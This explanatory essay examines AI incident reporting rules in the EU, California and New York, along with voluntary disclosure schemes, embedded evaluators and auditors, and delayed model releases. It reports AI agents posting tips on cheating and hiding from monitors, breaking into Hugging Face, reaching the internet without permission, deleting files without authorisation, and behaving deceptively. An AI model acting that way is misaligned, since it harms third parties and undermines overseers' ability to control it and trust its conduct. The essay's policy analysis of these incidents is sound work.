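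The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit assessment to December 2027, but the National Law Review reports that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

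### Testing the definitions on real incidents

In 2026, OpenAI's agents filled a dormant German wiki with tips on cheating and hiding from monitors. OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed such a standard, the EU code, but says the incident fits none of the code's categories cleanly. Anyone could edit the wiki, so this was hardly a serious cybersecurity breach, and the damage was mostly unwanted pages.

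The American definitions fit slightly better. Agents that share ways to hide from monitors may be deceiving their developer, but OpenAI could argue that posts on a wiki do not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A plain reading of the rules gives these results for the wiki and some other cases:

| Case | Reportable under the EU code? | Reportable in California or New York? |
|---|---|---|
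| Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes, within five days | Only if it involved sufficiently dangerous deception of OpenAI |
| German wiki | No clear category | Only on the same condition |
| Nearly all the files on a user's Mac erased | Perhaps, as serious harm to property | No |
| A suicide that a chatbot probably encouraged | Yes, within ten days | Probably not |
| A tax error that costs 1,000 users a day $50 each | Probably not | No |

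At that rate, the tax error would take about 55 years to cause $1 billion of damage. Even then, California and New York would not require a report, because the error would be neither a single incident nor one of the listed kinds of behaviour.

New York's lawmakers had considered a broader rule. An earlier version of the bill, posted on the New York State Senate's website, covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". One kind was a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, which describes the wiki incident well. Somebody would still have had to decide whether that incident was evidence of increased risk.

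In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied eight criteria of their own to ten incidents. They conclude that current rules often don't require escalation until harm is confirmed, even when the developer would never see that harm. If a model helps somebody make a weapon, for example, the developer may see the conversation but not the attack. The researchers would require immediate escalation in such cases, just as countries must report a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization.

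They also found that rules written for single events miss harm that builds up across many people. EU rules require banks and other financial firms to add together computer failures that have the same cause. For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose agreeing on a normal rate and requiring action when the rate changes abnormally. If developers had to report any doubling, for example, OpenAI would have had to report that GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance about two and a half times as often as the model before it.

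This would put a numerical failure rate into the law, but apply it after release, when there are enough conversations to measure it. The rule would have two weaknesses. A harm that had always been common would never trigger a report, and the developer would measure its own failures.

### Deadlines and doubts in Europe

A reporting deadline doesn't help a company detect an incident sooner. OpenAI's decisive alarm about its agents came 68 days after the first sign of trouble. If a reporting deadline had started then, the report would have been due by day 83 under California's 15-day limit and by day 71 under New York's three-day limit. New York's law has an advantage because its deadline can start once a developer knows enough to suspect an incident, so a company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion that one occurred.

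Incident response rules also depend on people following them. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a framework that covers incident response and explains how its practices fit the California law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). Two days earlier, its agents had reached the internet. One team had noticed, but the leaders who handled the July break-in did not know that it had.

It is also unclear how far the EU's rules cover a model that its developer never meant to release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question about agents that escape their tests. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in had to be reported but that future incidents may not have to be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in. It filed no formal report on another incident, known as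 "RubyGems", according to a Commission spokesperson quoted in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

### OpenAI's voluntary scheme

OpenAI announced its own disclosure rules on 16 September 2026. Fried and Sabin report that any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Employees who think the company is wrong to withhold a case can appeal to senior leaders.

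OpenAI's scheme goes further than the laws in some ways. The company says it will favour disclosure even when it is unsure whether an incident matters, so the scheme should cover something like the wiki. OpenAI also publishes its findings, so other developers can look for the same behaviour in their own agents, whereas reports under the EU code go to officials.

The scheme is weakest for the most serious cases. Complex incidents involving third parties generally go on a slower track, for which Fried and Sabin give no time limit. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have gone on this track. OpenAI may publish an early notice, but legal or security obligations can delay the details. The company made these rules itself and can change them.

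Critics don't think voluntary disclosure is enough. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, an organisation that studies AI models, told reporters that AI should meet the standards applied to other high-risk scientific research. The AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their summer incidents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI itself treats the scheme as a stopgap. Kai Chen of its alignment team said he hoped it would help inform shared standards and regulations.

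Public pressure may explain part of the new openness. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. Companies find a voluntary scheme easiest to keep while people are paying attention, but a legal duty would still apply when disclosure was embarrassing and nobody outside the company suspected anything.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

Companies sometimes hold back a model without being told to. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

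OpenAI made its decision on GPT-6.1 before release, and the decision had real consequences. This was a clear change from its earlier decisions. In April 2025, OpenAI overrode its expert testers' doubts about ChatGPT, and in 2026 it released GPT-5.6 after seeing the model delete things it had no permission to delete. The GPT-6.1 decision still fell well short of reliability certification, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself. A company under more financial pressure could have judged the same results differently.

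GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November and had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. That is encouraging, but without a score for GPT-6.1 on the same tests, nobody can tell how much the delay helped.

### Outside evaluators and auditors

Outsiders can now observe such decisions more closely. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

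OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

This could correct a weakness in the review of the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI limited the outside researchers to roughly the week around the breach. An evaluator already inside the company in May might have heard about the forbidden internet access and asked why the test was still running. But these evaluators are there by agreement with the company, and the agreed scope may leave out the source of the next problem. METR can also only publish what it finds, and can't order the company to change as a bank regulator can.

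Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They did so to carry out a voluntary accord they signed with the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have no common standard to check against for the first month.

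### How to design a reporting system

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied how nine American industries report incidents, including aviation, nuclear power, medicines and pesticides. They identify seven choices that a designer has to make:

- whether the aim is to learn from incidents or to hold companies accountable;
- who reports, and to whom;
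- whether to cover safety, security or violations of rights;
- how close to actual harm an event must come;
- whether reporting is compulsory;
- who may know the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does with the report.

The first choice affects most of the others. A system for learning needs people to admit mistakes, which they are less likely to do if a report could lead to a fine. Wei and Heim find that systems with both aims are therefore rare, and suggest that governments may need several systems, each with a single aim.

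The Aviation Safety Reporting System is a good example of a voluntary system for learning from safety incidents. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but it chose NASA, which does not regulate them, to run the system. NASA can promise anonymity and some protection from liability, so people in aviation have more reason to trust it.

The AI laws lean towards accountability. The AI Office receives reports and can impose fines. Developers report to the emergency services agency in California and to an office in the financial regulator in New York, and both states can penalise developers that fail to report. Both states exempt the reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries, which New York will not start publishing until 2028. A developer in California could therefore make a mistake that a competitor had reported to the state months before.

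A confidential channel like NASA's might have helped in May 2026, when an OpenAI team noticed that agents had reached the internet. The law may not have required the company to report anything at that point, but an outside body could have recorded the near miss and warned other developers. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation because only a few companies train the most advanced models, and a detailed account of an unusual test could easily identify the team that ran it.

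Under the EU code, if a near miss undermines the case that a model is safe, the developer must update its risk report and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of finalising it. But the developer decides whether a near miss undermines that case.

Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people, because no single group sees every incident. Information about pesticide poisoning in the United States comes from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres, among others. For AI, the sources might include the wiki's moderators, the software maintainer who refused malicious code, and the accountants who correct a chatbot's tax figures. California and New York both let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the narrow definition of such incidents excludes most of what these people would see.

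### Resilience or limits on release

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put less effort into controlling release. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that governments should mainly build resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They argued for ordinary policy of this kind again in May 2026.

Some people expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If so, there is time for ordinary laws, professional standards and technical defences to adapt.

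They also doubt that a model's developer is in the best position to stop misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for marketing or fraud. An email service can see who sent the message, how many people received it and where its links lead, so it has a better chance of blocking the fraud. Limits on release are also hard to enforce as the cost of building a given model falls. If such limits leave the world dependent on a few companies' models, a flaw in one could affect nearly everyone at once.

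This is persuasive for frequent, limited harms such as email fraud, where defenders can learn from each attempt. The usual reply is that some harms spread faster than people can adapt. The EU code's list of features that can make a risk systemic includes harm that may outpace efforts to contain it and harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse, and a contagious disease could have both properties.

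Software security offers some evidence on how quickly defences adapt. Despite the industry's decades of practice at resilience, organisations often take months to patch flaws that attackers are already using, and in 2026 AI found flaws in open-source software far faster than maintainers could fix them. Slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face, because agents from a test at another company broke into its systems.

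Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that limits are hard to enforce still stands, so the main benefit of holding back a model is probably time to prepare defenses. Suppose that laboratories need a year to start screening all orders for dangerous DNA, and that a new model would make such orders much more useful to an attacker. If its developer waits eight months and competitors release nothing similar, the unprotected period falls from twelve months to four. If a competitor releases an equally capable model after three months, the period falls only to nine. If nobody works on the screening during the delay, the unprotected period still lasts twelve months but starts later.
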